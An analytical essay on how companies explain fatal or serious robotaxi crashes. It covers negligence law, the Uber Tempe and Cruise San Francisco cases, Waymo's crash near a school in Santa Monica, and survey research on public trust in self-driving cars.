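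Self-driving cars may also benefit other vulnerable groups. Besides the drop in pedestrian injuries, Slotkin cites Waymo's own figure of 84% fewer crashes with cyclists, though the independent IIHS comparison had too few such crashes to confirm it. The Los Angeles Times' *I feel safer around a Waymo* (2026) reports that Kendra Ramsey, who heads the California Bicycle Coalition, considers Waymo's expansion a safety benefit. It also quotes Jessie Wolinsky, a legally blind woman who has taken 644 Waymo rides and values being safe from assault by a driver, a benefit that no crash comparison includes. These gains are a good reason to keep the cars in service, but they do not justify leaving a known danger to road workers or costumed children in place.

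### Too rare for anyone to be blamed

Negligence law differs between countries and between American states, but courts commonly consider whether that kind of harm was foreseeable and whether the defendant took reasonable precautions. A company that defends itself by arguing that the case was rare therefore has to show either that a reasonable company would have disregarded the danger or that it could not reasonably have done more itself.

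The defence that an accident was too unlikely to guard against can succeed. In *Bolton v Stone* (1951), a cricket ball flew out of a ground in England and hit a woman in the road. Balls had left the ground only about six times in 30 years, and the House of Lords found the club not liable. But in *The Wagon Mound (No 2)* (1966), where a ship had spilled oil into Sydney Harbour, the judges held that even a small risk of fire required action when preventing it was easy.

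The American judge Learned Hand put the comparison into a formula in 1947. A defendant is negligent if

B < P · L

where B is the burden of a precaution, P the probability of harm without it, and L the size of the loss. The result depends on whose probability one uses. Suppose a single car has a one-in-10,000 chance of killing a costumed child on Halloween evening. Its driver could reasonably think the danger remote. A company with 4,000 such cars should expect 0.4 deaths that evening. If one values a life at $10 million, P · L is $4 million, and driving more slowly for four hours would surely cost much less. So a danger may be too rare for one driver to plan for and still be common enough that the company must.

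Whether an event is foreseeable also depends on how specifically it is described. Nobody could predict that a particular child would cross a particular street dressed as Enderman, but courts do not usually require that. In *Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963), a boy was badly burned when a paraffin lamp beside an open manhole exploded. He won because burns from a lamp were foreseeable, even though the explosion was not. Koopman and Widen write that the company whose robotaxi dragged a pedestrian in 2023 tried to portray the crash as an unforeseeable freak event. Another car had thrown her into the robotaxi's path, which was unusual, but any developer could foresee that a car might hit someone and would then need to locate the person before moving.

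Costumes on Halloween are easy to foresee at this level, however few of them the training data contain. Google staged its costume party in 2015, and Waymo has since published examples of real and simulated dinosaur suits. On 29 October 2026, Tesla joked "Trick or treaters beware" in a post about its driverless Cybercab, which it drove around Austin with skeletons inside, according to the Hindi newspaper Amar Ujala (2026). Tesla would now find it awkward to argue that it had not thought about trick-or-treating children, though the post is not evidence of how well the car detects them.

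In the Santa Monica crash, it is harder to judge whether Waymo did enough about the danger than whether it could have foreseen it. Ámbito's *Un robotaxi atropelló a un menor de edad en California* (2026) reports that the Waymo car hit the child two blocks from an elementary school at drop-off time, with other children, a crossing guard and double-parked cars nearby. NHTSA is examining whether the car was appropriately cautious there. Waymo says its car hit the child at under 6 mph and that a human driver in the same situation would have done so at about 14 mph.

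Waymo's comparison covers what happened after the child appeared, whereas NHTSA is mainly asking about the car's speed beforehand. For equally hard braking, the distance needed to slow from speed *v* to speed *u* is proportional to *v*² − *u*². Slowing from 17 mph to 6 mph therefore takes as much distance as stopping from √(17² − 6²), or about 15.9 mph. If Waymo's speeds are right, a car approaching at 15 mph would have stopped before reaching the child.

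Hindsight makes this look easier than it was, since a child who appeared a metre closer would have required an even lower speed. But Waymo's cars already slow down as a precaution. A Westword reporter noticed in *We tried Denver's new Waymo self-driving taxis* (2026) that the car slowed to well below the speed limit when it passed people standing at the roadside. It is therefore fair to ask whether the car at the school slowed enough beside the parked cars.

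The blame claim is most convincing when a company can show what it did before the crash. Suppose it had tested its cars with dozens of costumes, slowed them on Halloween and checked recordings for missed pedestrians, but one of its cars still killed a child whose costume defeated every sensor. One could reasonably conclude that nobody had been careless. The engineers would still have to count the death. Under Koopman and Widen's proposed definition, whether a loss occurred does not depend on who was to blame.

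### "Edge case" as an excuse and as a diagnosis

Koopman complains that companies too often use "edge case" to deflect attention from an embarrassing news story. In the usual online argument about a video of a robotaxi's mistake, he says, supporters call the situation rare, other people answer that it has happened to them, and the supporters reply that nobody was hurt or that the cars are always improving. Koopman objects that "getting lucky doesn't scale", so a potentially severe event is a safety problem even when it causes no harm.

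NHTSA raised a similar objection in a July 2026 letter to developers about driverless cars that interfere with first responders. "Emergency scenes are not rare or extreme 'edge cases,'" NHTSA wrote, and it called the failure to detect and respond to them a functional insufficiency. A city's fire engines go out every day, even though a fire may be rare on any one street.

In June, CNN reported finding hundreds of incidents in which robotaxis allegedly made dangerous manoeuvres or struggled with obstacles. Waymo used similar language in its reply, saying, according to Scripps News, that these were largely isolated incidents and that the overwhelming majority of rides are uneventful. This is probably true per mile, since Waymo's fleet alone drives millions of miles a week. But it doesn't show whether the incidents have a common cause, and outsiders need to know that to judge whether they are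 isolated. The school-bus and construction-zone failures give them good reason to ask.

Still, "edge case" can be an accurate engineering diagnosis. If a car misses a child dressed in boxes because its training data contain no such children, the term, in Koopman's sense, correctly identifies the cause and suggests a remedy. Blaming a faulty camera or programmers who forgot about pedestrians would be misleading. Such a diagnosis is compatible with NHTSA's statement, because emergency scenes can be common in a city and still under-represented in a company's data. In that case, the diagnosis is a criticism of the company, which failed to collect examples of something it should have expected.

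Koopman's definition is broad enough to cover almost any mistake, which makes rarity easier to use as an excuse. The claim that a case was rare becomes informative when the company adds details that outsiders could check: how many similar examples its training data contained, how often the car fails on new ones in tests, and what its cars will do differently until the fix is ready. If the case was a child dressed in boxes, those interim changes should include a plan for the next Halloween.

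## Public trust after a fatal crash

If a robotaxi killed a child dressed in painted cardboard boxes, people would hear an explanation within a day or two, long before investigators had finished analysing the car's recordings. After Uber's test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe on 18 March 2018, the police gave the first official explanation, which was that the crash had been unavoidable. Three months later, they concluded that it had been avoidable.

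### The first account in Tempe

The woman who died was Elaine Herzberg, aged 49. The next day, Tempe's police chief, Sylvia Moir, said that Uber was likely not at fault (Jenkins, 2018, *Police Say Uber Is Likely Not at Fault*). After watching video from the car, she told the San Francisco Chronicle that the collision would have been hard to avoid with either a human or a computer driving, because Herzberg had come out of the shadows into the road. She then told a second newspaper that the crash was "unavoidable". News outlets worldwide repeated her view when her department had only just begun investigating (Phoenix New Times, *Tempe Police Chief Regrets Premature Blabbing About Self-Driving Uber Crash*).

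Moir's detectives reported on 21 June that the crash was "entirely avoidable". The safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, whose job was to watch the road and take over if the system failed, had repeatedly looked below the dashboard in the moments before impact. Her phone had been streaming a television show up to the minute of the crash. The street was better lit than it looked in the video. Moir told Phoenix New Times that she regretted the distraction her remarks had caused, but did not say she should have kept quiet.

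The video also made it look as if the car had less time to react than it did, because the radar had detected Herzberg more than three seconds before she became visible in the footage. People who judge such a crash from the video alone will therefore tend to excuse the car.

Uber stopped all testing on public roads the day after the crash. Arizona's governor suspended the company's permission to test there on 26 March, and Uber closed its Tempe operation in May. It resumed testing on 20 December, on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh at no more than 25 mph. Each car now carried two employees, and a camera alerted a supervisor if the one in the driver's seat looked away from the road for several seconds. Uber sold its self-driving division to another developer, Aurora, two years later.

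The NTSB, whose job is to find causes rather than assign blame, identified more causes than either police account. It named Vasquez's distraction as the probable cause and found that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its force. It also found that people monitoring a machine that usually works typically become inattentive for long periods, and that Uber had done too little to counter this. In autumn 2017 Uber had cut each car's crew from two people to one, which let it run more cars. It had cameras pointed at its operators but seldom checked the recordings. The checks it made between April 2017 and February 2018 caught 18 operators breaking its phone rules. The investigators found no sign that anyone had looked at Vasquez's recordings. They also listed among the causes Herzberg's decision to cross away from a crosswalk while impaired by drugs,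 and Arizona's weak oversight of testing.

Vasquez and other operators told investigators that they routinely encountered pedestrians crossing away from crosswalks. Uber had trained them for this on a closed course, using motorised dummies. Yet its software did not treat crossing there as something a pedestrian might intend to do. Since Uber had trained its staff for this common hazard, it could not credibly have called Herzberg's death a rare case.

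### One person in court

Prosecutors declined to charge Uber. In September 2020 they announced a negligent homicide charge against Vasquez, who pleaded not guilty, according to DW's *Safety driver charged in fatal Uber crash* (2020). Nearly three years later she pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation.

NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023) reports the arguments at the hearing. Vasquez's lawyers said she had been looking at a work messaging program on a company phone while the television show played on her own phone on the passenger seat. This conflicts with the NTSB's finding that her personal phone distracted her. They also argued that Uber should share the blame because it had put her in the car alone, which made a crash inevitable. The prosecutor replied that Vasquez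 had one job, to keep her eyes on the road. Both arguments can be right, because a person can do a task worse than she should even when her employer has given her one that people predictably do badly.

*Blaming humans in autonomous vehicle accidents* (Awad, Levine and colleagues, 2018), a preprint released in the month of the crash, reported experiments on almost this situation. Participants read short stories in which a car kills a pedestrian. Most of the cars had a main driver and a standby driver who could override it, and each could be a human or a machine. Participants rated how much each driver was to blame and how much each had caused the death. The machine's score combined ratings of the car and the company that made it.

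When only one driver made a mistake, that driver scored about 60 points more than the other on a 100-point scale, whether it was a human or a machine. When the main driver failed to avoid the pedestrian and the standby driver failed to step in, the human scored about 17 points more than the machine in the first study, which analyzed responses from 786 people.

The second study included the arrangement in Tempe, with a machine driving and a human on standby. When both failed, the machine scored 59.5 for blame and the human about 70. When a fully autonomous car made the same mistake, the machine scored 75.6. The car and its maker therefore received about 16 points less blame when a human had also failed. Participants had rated the human and the machine as equally competent, so lower expectations of the machine do not seem to explain the gap.

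Awad and colleagues concluded that juries might be too lenient with companies whose cars share control with a person, and that national rules might be needed instead. The outcome in Tempe fits that prediction but is weak evidence for it. Prosecutors decided whom to charge, the plea meant that no jury heard the case, and a person is usually easier to charge under criminal law than a company. A third study, in which the drivers had to choose between hitting one pedestrian and hitting five, found no such gap in blame. The result matters most for companies that have removed the human altogether, because no safety driver can absorb part of the blame if one of their cars kills a child in a costume.

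### Polls before and after Tempe

Several polls and one large collection of tweets allow a comparison of opinion before and after the crash.

| Measure | Before the crash | After the crash |
|---|---|---|
| US drivers too afraid to ride in a fully self-driving car | 63% (late 2017) | 73% (5 to 8 April) |
| US adults who think self-driving cars are less safe than human drivers | 36% (11 to 16 January) | 50% (29 March to 1 April) |
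| US adults who think they are safer | 33% | 27% |
| Tweets about self-driving technology that were negative | 14% (15 days before) | 46% (15 days after) |

The first row comes from AAA's *American Trust in Autonomous Vehicle Slips* (2018). The rise was steepest among millennials, from 49% to 64%. AAA also found that 63% of adults would feel less safe walking or cycling near a self-driving car, a situation closer to Herzberg's than riding in one. The poll after the crash had 1,014 participants and a margin of error of 4 points, according to Government Technology's *Self Driving Cars Still Scare a Majority of Americans*. If the earlier poll was about as large, the margin of error on the difference is nearly 6 points, so the 10-point rise is unlikely to be due to chance.

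The next two rows come from Morning Consult's *Americans Less Trusting of Self-Driving Safety Following High-Profile Accidents*, which polled about 2,200 adults each time. *Effects of the autonomous vehicle crashes on public perception of the technology* (Penmetsa, Sheinidashtegol and colleagues, 2021) analysed more than 1.7 million tweets. It found the largest change, but this result is the hardest to interpret because software that scores the mood of tweets may count words such as "killed" as negative. Neutral reports of a death could therefore raise the negative share even if nobody had changed their mind.

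None of these comparisons isolates the effect of the Uber crash. On 23 March, five days after Herzberg's death, a Tesla running Autopilot, the company's driver-assistance system, hit a highway barrier in California, and its driver died. By the time of Morning Consult's second poll, 60% of adults had heard at least something about the Uber crash and 40% about the Tesla one. Amitai Bin-Nun, who worked for a group that supports self-driving cars, told the pollster that the public often lumps the two technologies together.

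The polls also came after Moir had called the crash unavoidable and before her detectives contradicted her. Trust fell even though the first official explanation favoured Uber. It might have fallen further without her remarks, but the polls cannot show this.

Distrust was also common before the crash. In May 2017, 56% of Americans said they would not want to ride in a driverless car, according to Pew Research Center's *Americans had concerns about self-driving cars before fatal Arizona accident*. AAA's measure of fear was even higher, at 78% in early 2017, according to Korosec (2018), in *Consumer Trust in Self-Driving Car Technology Has Made a Sudden U-Turn*. It fell 15 points during the year and rose 10 after the crash, so drivers were still less afraid after Herzberg's death than they had been 15 months before. Because the measure had moved 15 points in a year without such a death, the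 10-point rise is only a rough estimate of the crash's effect.

*Automated Vehicle Failure* (Tapiro, Wyman and colleagues, 2022) reports an online survey that was already running when the crash happened. It collected responses from 1,409 American adults between early March and 30 April 2018. After the crash, people's general impression of automated vehicles, trust, acceptance and sense of safety all fell significantly. The first three returned to their earlier levels after about a month, but the sense of safety had not recovered when the survey ended. This design is better than two polls months apart because it includes responses from shortly before the crash. But different people answered on different days, so some of the changes could reflect who happened to respond.

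AAA's figures suggest a slower recovery. A year after the crash, 71% of respondents were still afraid to ride in a self-driving car, according to AASHTO Journal's *AAA Survey*. Both results could be true if people quickly regained a favourable view of the technology in general but remained unwilling to ride in it. That would also fit the survey by Tapiro and colleagues, in which the sense of safety was the only measure that did not recover.

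### What Cruise left out

In the Cruise case the pedestrian survived, but the company's account of the crash caused a separate scandal. On the evening of 2 October 2023, a car driven by a human hit a woman crossing a road in San Francisco and threw her in front of a driverless Cruise car, which hit her and stopped. Its software misclassified the collision as a side impact, so the car pulled over towards the kerb, dragging her about 20 feet at up to 7 mph.

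Cruise's first public statements emphasised the other driver, who had fled, and said that the robotaxi had braked hard, but left out that it had dragged a pedestrian. The next day Cruise's staff held video meetings with state, city and federal officials and tried to play the full recording, which showed the dragging. Quinn Emanuel, a law firm that Cruise and its owner General Motors hired to investigate, reported in January 2024 that poor internet connections had interfered with the video in some meetings. More than 100 employees knew about the dragging by then, but the staff in the meetings did not describe it aloud, relying on the video to show it.

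California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) said that Cruise had shown it only the part of the video up to the first stop, and that it had learned of the dragging from another agency. On 24 October it suspended Cruise's permits for driverless cars on the grounds that the cars were not safe for public use and that the company had misrepresented their safety.

Quinn Emanuel's report blamed poor leadership, mistakes of judgement and an "us versus them" attitude towards officials, but did not find that Cruise's leaders had set out to deceive regulators. Cruise paid for the report, so its conclusion about intent deserves some suspicion. Its account of the facts is fairly credible because it was so damaging to Cruise. Federal authorities later took a harsher view. In September 2024 Cruise agreed to pay NHTSA $1.5 million over incomplete crash reports, and in November it admitted to prosecutors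 that it had submitted a false report and agreed to pay $500,000. California's utilities regulator had already fined it $112,500.

The service never recovered. Cruise stopped all driverless operations in the United States two days after the DMV's order and recalled 950 cars to change how they respond after a collision. Its chief executive, Kyle Vogt, resigned in November, and in December the company dismissed nine executives and cut about a quarter of its staff. It returned to some cities in 2024 with human drivers aboard. In December 2024 General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business, citing growing competition and the time and money the business would need. Losing the permits made both problems worse, but a company with cheaper or better technology might have survived the loss.

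The Tempe and San Francisco crashes differ in ways that make it hard to tell whether concealment harms a company more than a death does. Uber was back on public roads nine months after its car killed someone, while Cruise lost its driverless permits over a crash that the pedestrian survived. But Uber was testing with an employee at the wheel and resumed on a one-mile loop, whereas Cruise was running a commercial service without drivers, in a state with a stricter permit system. The software failures also differed. Cruise's car began to move again with a person underneath it, which could have justified a suspension even if the company had described it fully on the first morning.

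Cruise's case also shows that losing regulators' trust is different from losing the public's. AAA's yearly survey found that 68% of US drivers were afraid to ride in a self-driving car in January 2023 and 66% in January 2024, three months after the crash. A national survey could easily miss a loss of trust in San Francisco, or one that lasted only weeks. Still, the service closed in October 2023 because of a decision by one state agency, whose officials had to rely on what the company told them.

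### "A human would have hit harder"

Waymo was much more forthcoming after one of its driverless cars hit a child in Santa Monica in January 2026. The company contacted NHTSA the same day, and the child had only minor injuries. In a statement that Fox News printed in full, Waymo said the car slowed from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before impact, whereas its peer-reviewed model predicted that a fully attentive human driver would have hit the child at 14 mph. Waymo said this difference demonstrated the safety benefit of its technology.

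The comparison is plausible, though limited. If both drivers brake at 7 metres per second squared, the car needs about 3.6 metres to slow from 17 to 6 mph, and the human covers about 1.3 metres while slowing from 17 to 14. The human would therefore have started braking about 2.3 metres later, which takes about 0.3 seconds at 17 mph. A computer could easily react that much faster than an attentive person. An impact at 14 mph has more than five times the energy of one at 6 mph, because energy grows with the square of speed.

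Outsiders cannot properly check the figure, because Waymo's statement does not give the child's distance from the car when it first detected them. The comparison also does not settle whether the car should have approached more slowly. News reports, including Thubron's *NHTSA opens investigation into Waymo after robotaxi hits child near school*, nonetheless repeated the 14 mph figure. A company that discloses a crash promptly can also choose the first comparison that people hear, much as Moir did for Uber.

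This defence works only if the car recognised the child immediately. It would fail in the case of the cardboard boxes. If the software had labelled the child as a bin and braked late, an attentive human would probably have done better, and the same model would be evidence against the company.

### A death under supervised driving

On 22 October 2026, at about 2:35 a.m., a Tesla killed a 71-year-old man who was trying to cross Interstate 80 on foot in Vallejo, California. The 26-year-old driver told officers that the car was in "Full Self-Driving" mode, according to *Elderly Man Killed By Tesla In Self-Driving Mode on I-80 In Vallejo* (Barmann, 2026). Tesla says that this mode, despite its name, requires a driver who stays in control at all times. It is therefore a supervised system, and the death should not be counted in the safety record of driverless cars.

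After watching the car's video, the California Highway Patrol said the Tesla had braked and steered left to avoid the man but was travelling at 70 mph when it hit him. At least one other vehicle then hit him and left the scene. Public accounts that day did not establish whether the software or the driver had braked, and it was the driver who said the mode was on. Tesla's logs could probably settle both points. Officers did not cite the driver at the scene but said prosecutors could still bring charges if the investigation found him responsible.

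Experiments by Awad and colleagues suggest that if both the software and the driver reacted too late, people will probably blame the driver more. If only the software made a mistake, for example by overriding a driver who was steering clear, the driver's presence should protect Tesla from blame much less.

Barmann also reports that a Tesla in the same mode killed a 71-year-old woman on an Arizona freeway in 2023, and that the company settled her family's lawsuit earlier in 2026. Two deaths are too few to establish a rate, and human drivers also kill people who walk on freeways. A company might call a pedestrian on a freeway before dawn a rare event, but anyone who describes the more recent death as a freak event has to explain what the company learned from the one in 2023.

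### How safe people say the cars must be

People's reaction to a death may depend on how safe they expected the car to be. *How safe is safe enough?* (Shariff, Bonnefon and Rahwan, 2021) measured those expectations in surveys of Americans. The first survey had 1,745 usable responses from a sample chosen to represent the country. Half the participants imagined a ride-hailing trip in a self-driving car, and the other half imagined a trip with a human driver whose safety record the company had calculated. Each then used a slider to set the minimum safety they would accept, from 0% (as many crashes as the average driver) to 100% (no crashes).

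Only 11% said they would ride in a self-driving car that was 10% safer than the average driver. This is a problem for the argument that companies should launch cars as soon as they are slightly better than human drivers, because the cars save lives only if people ride in them.

The survey also asked participants what share of crashes would disappear if everyone drove as they do. The median answer was 66%. People who rated themselves as more than 10% safer than average had about a tenth of other participants' odds of accepting a car that was 10% safer. For cars with higher levels of safety, the ratio was about a quarter. Participants could not use the slider to rate themselves as worse than average, so a second survey, with 896 responses in the analysis, asked people to rank themselves among all drivers. It found the same pattern, but weaker.

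People were also stricter with machines than with human drivers, especially at high levels of safety. In the first survey, among participants who did not think themselves 90% safer than average, the odds of accepting a driver 90% safer than average were about twice as high for a human as for a machine. In the second survey, the corresponding odds for a driver safer than 90% of others were more than five times as high for a human. For a driver 10% safer than average, there was no clear difference in the first survey. In the second, the odds for a driver safer than half of all drivers were about twice as high for a human.

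Shariff and colleagues then ran an experiment to test whether correcting people's inflated view of their own driving would lower their demands, and reported that the biases were very hard to overcome. The first survey calls for some caution because it measured both self-rating and demanded safety with the same kind of slider. People who tend to push sliders to the right would produce a link between the two answers even if they never compared the car with themselves. The questions were also hypothetical, and people may accept a ride in practice that they would refuse in a survey.

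In *How Safe Is Safe Enough for Self-Driving Vehicles?* (2019), Peng Liu, Run Yang and Zhigang Xu asked 499 people whether various levels of traffic risk were acceptable. Some were told that the risk came from self-driving cars, others that it came from human drivers. Each tenfold increase in risk lowered acceptance by about the same number of percentage points. Comparing the two groups, the researchers estimated that self-driving cars would have to be four to five times as safe as human drivers for people to tolerate them equally. Half of the respondents wanted the risk to be about a hundred times lower than the current traffic risk.

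Being four to five times as safe means causing 75% to 80% less harm. Waymo's reported 82% reduction in injury crashes would narrowly meet that standard, if people judge by injuries and believe the company's figure. Nobody can yet show a hundredfold reduction. Slotkin believes that Waymo's cars are safer, but argues that making a machine feel safe is a separate task from making it safe. The industry's main problem, according to Slotkin, is that good safety data has not raised public trust.

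AAA's later figures partly support him. In early 2025, 61% of US drivers were afraid to ride in a self-driving car, down from 73% in April 2018, just after Herzberg's death. But only 13% said they would trust one, down from 20%. Taken at face value, these figures suggest that years of driverless service have made Americans less afraid but not more trusting. The share who were unsure grew from 7% to about a quarter, though part of that increase may come from AAA's move from telephone interviews to a mostly online panel, where people may find it easier to choose "unsure".

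### Calling a death a rare case

Participants in these experiments did not read any company's explanation of a death, so the results do not show whether calling a death a rare case would reassure people. Awad and colleagues varied who was driving and who made the mistake. Shariff and colleagues varied whether the driver was a person or a machine, and Liu, Yang and Xu varied the level of risk as well.

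Calling the circumstances of a fatal crash "rare" could either help or hurt public trust in the company. People often blame someone less for unforeseeable harm, and "rare" suggests that nobody could have foreseen the crash. But parents whose child wears an unusual coat or uses a wheelchair may take it to mean that the company has not prepared its cars for their child. The word also doesn't show that the company will prevent the next death.

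The real cases cannot settle the question either, because each combined the effects of the crash, the explanation and the company's candour. The surveys give good evidence that trust fell after the Tempe crash, and weaker evidence about how long the fall lasted. They cannot separate the effect of the death from that of the police chief's explanation a day later, or entirely from that of the Tesla crash that followed. Running the same survey just before and just after 21 June, when the detectives contradicted her, would have helped to isolate the effect of the explanation.

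Cruise's case gives better evidence about candour, but only about how much it matters to regulators. The DMV listed misrepresentation as a reason for its order, and the federal penalties were for what the company had left out of its reports, so officials punished the lack of disclosure as well as the crash. How much it mattered to the public is unknown, though research on other kinds of corporate crisis suggests that it probably does matter. In an experiment reported in *Stealing Thunder* (2005), Laura Arpan and David Roskos-Ewoldsen found that a company seemed more credible when it revealed bad news itself than when others revealed it first.

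A fairly simple experiment could separate the three effects. Participants would read that a robotaxi had killed a child in a cardboard costume, while a comparison group would read about the same company without a crash. The crash story would include the company's statement that the case was extremely rare, its statement that the software had mistaken the child for a bin, or no explanation. Each of these three stories would have one version in which the company disclosed at once that its cars had missed costumed children in tests, and another in which journalists revealed this a week later. If trust scores on a 100-point scale typically vary by about 25 points between people, detecting a 5-point difference between two of the six versions would take roughly 400 readers of each, or 2,400 in total, plus the comparison group.

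The experiment should also ask participants again after a second, similar crash, when they can check a claim of rarity. Suppose the company had said its fleet would have such a crash about once in ten years, and another happened within a year. If the estimate was right, the chance of that was only about 10%. A company that had admitted the mistake without calling it rare would not have to withdraw that claim.
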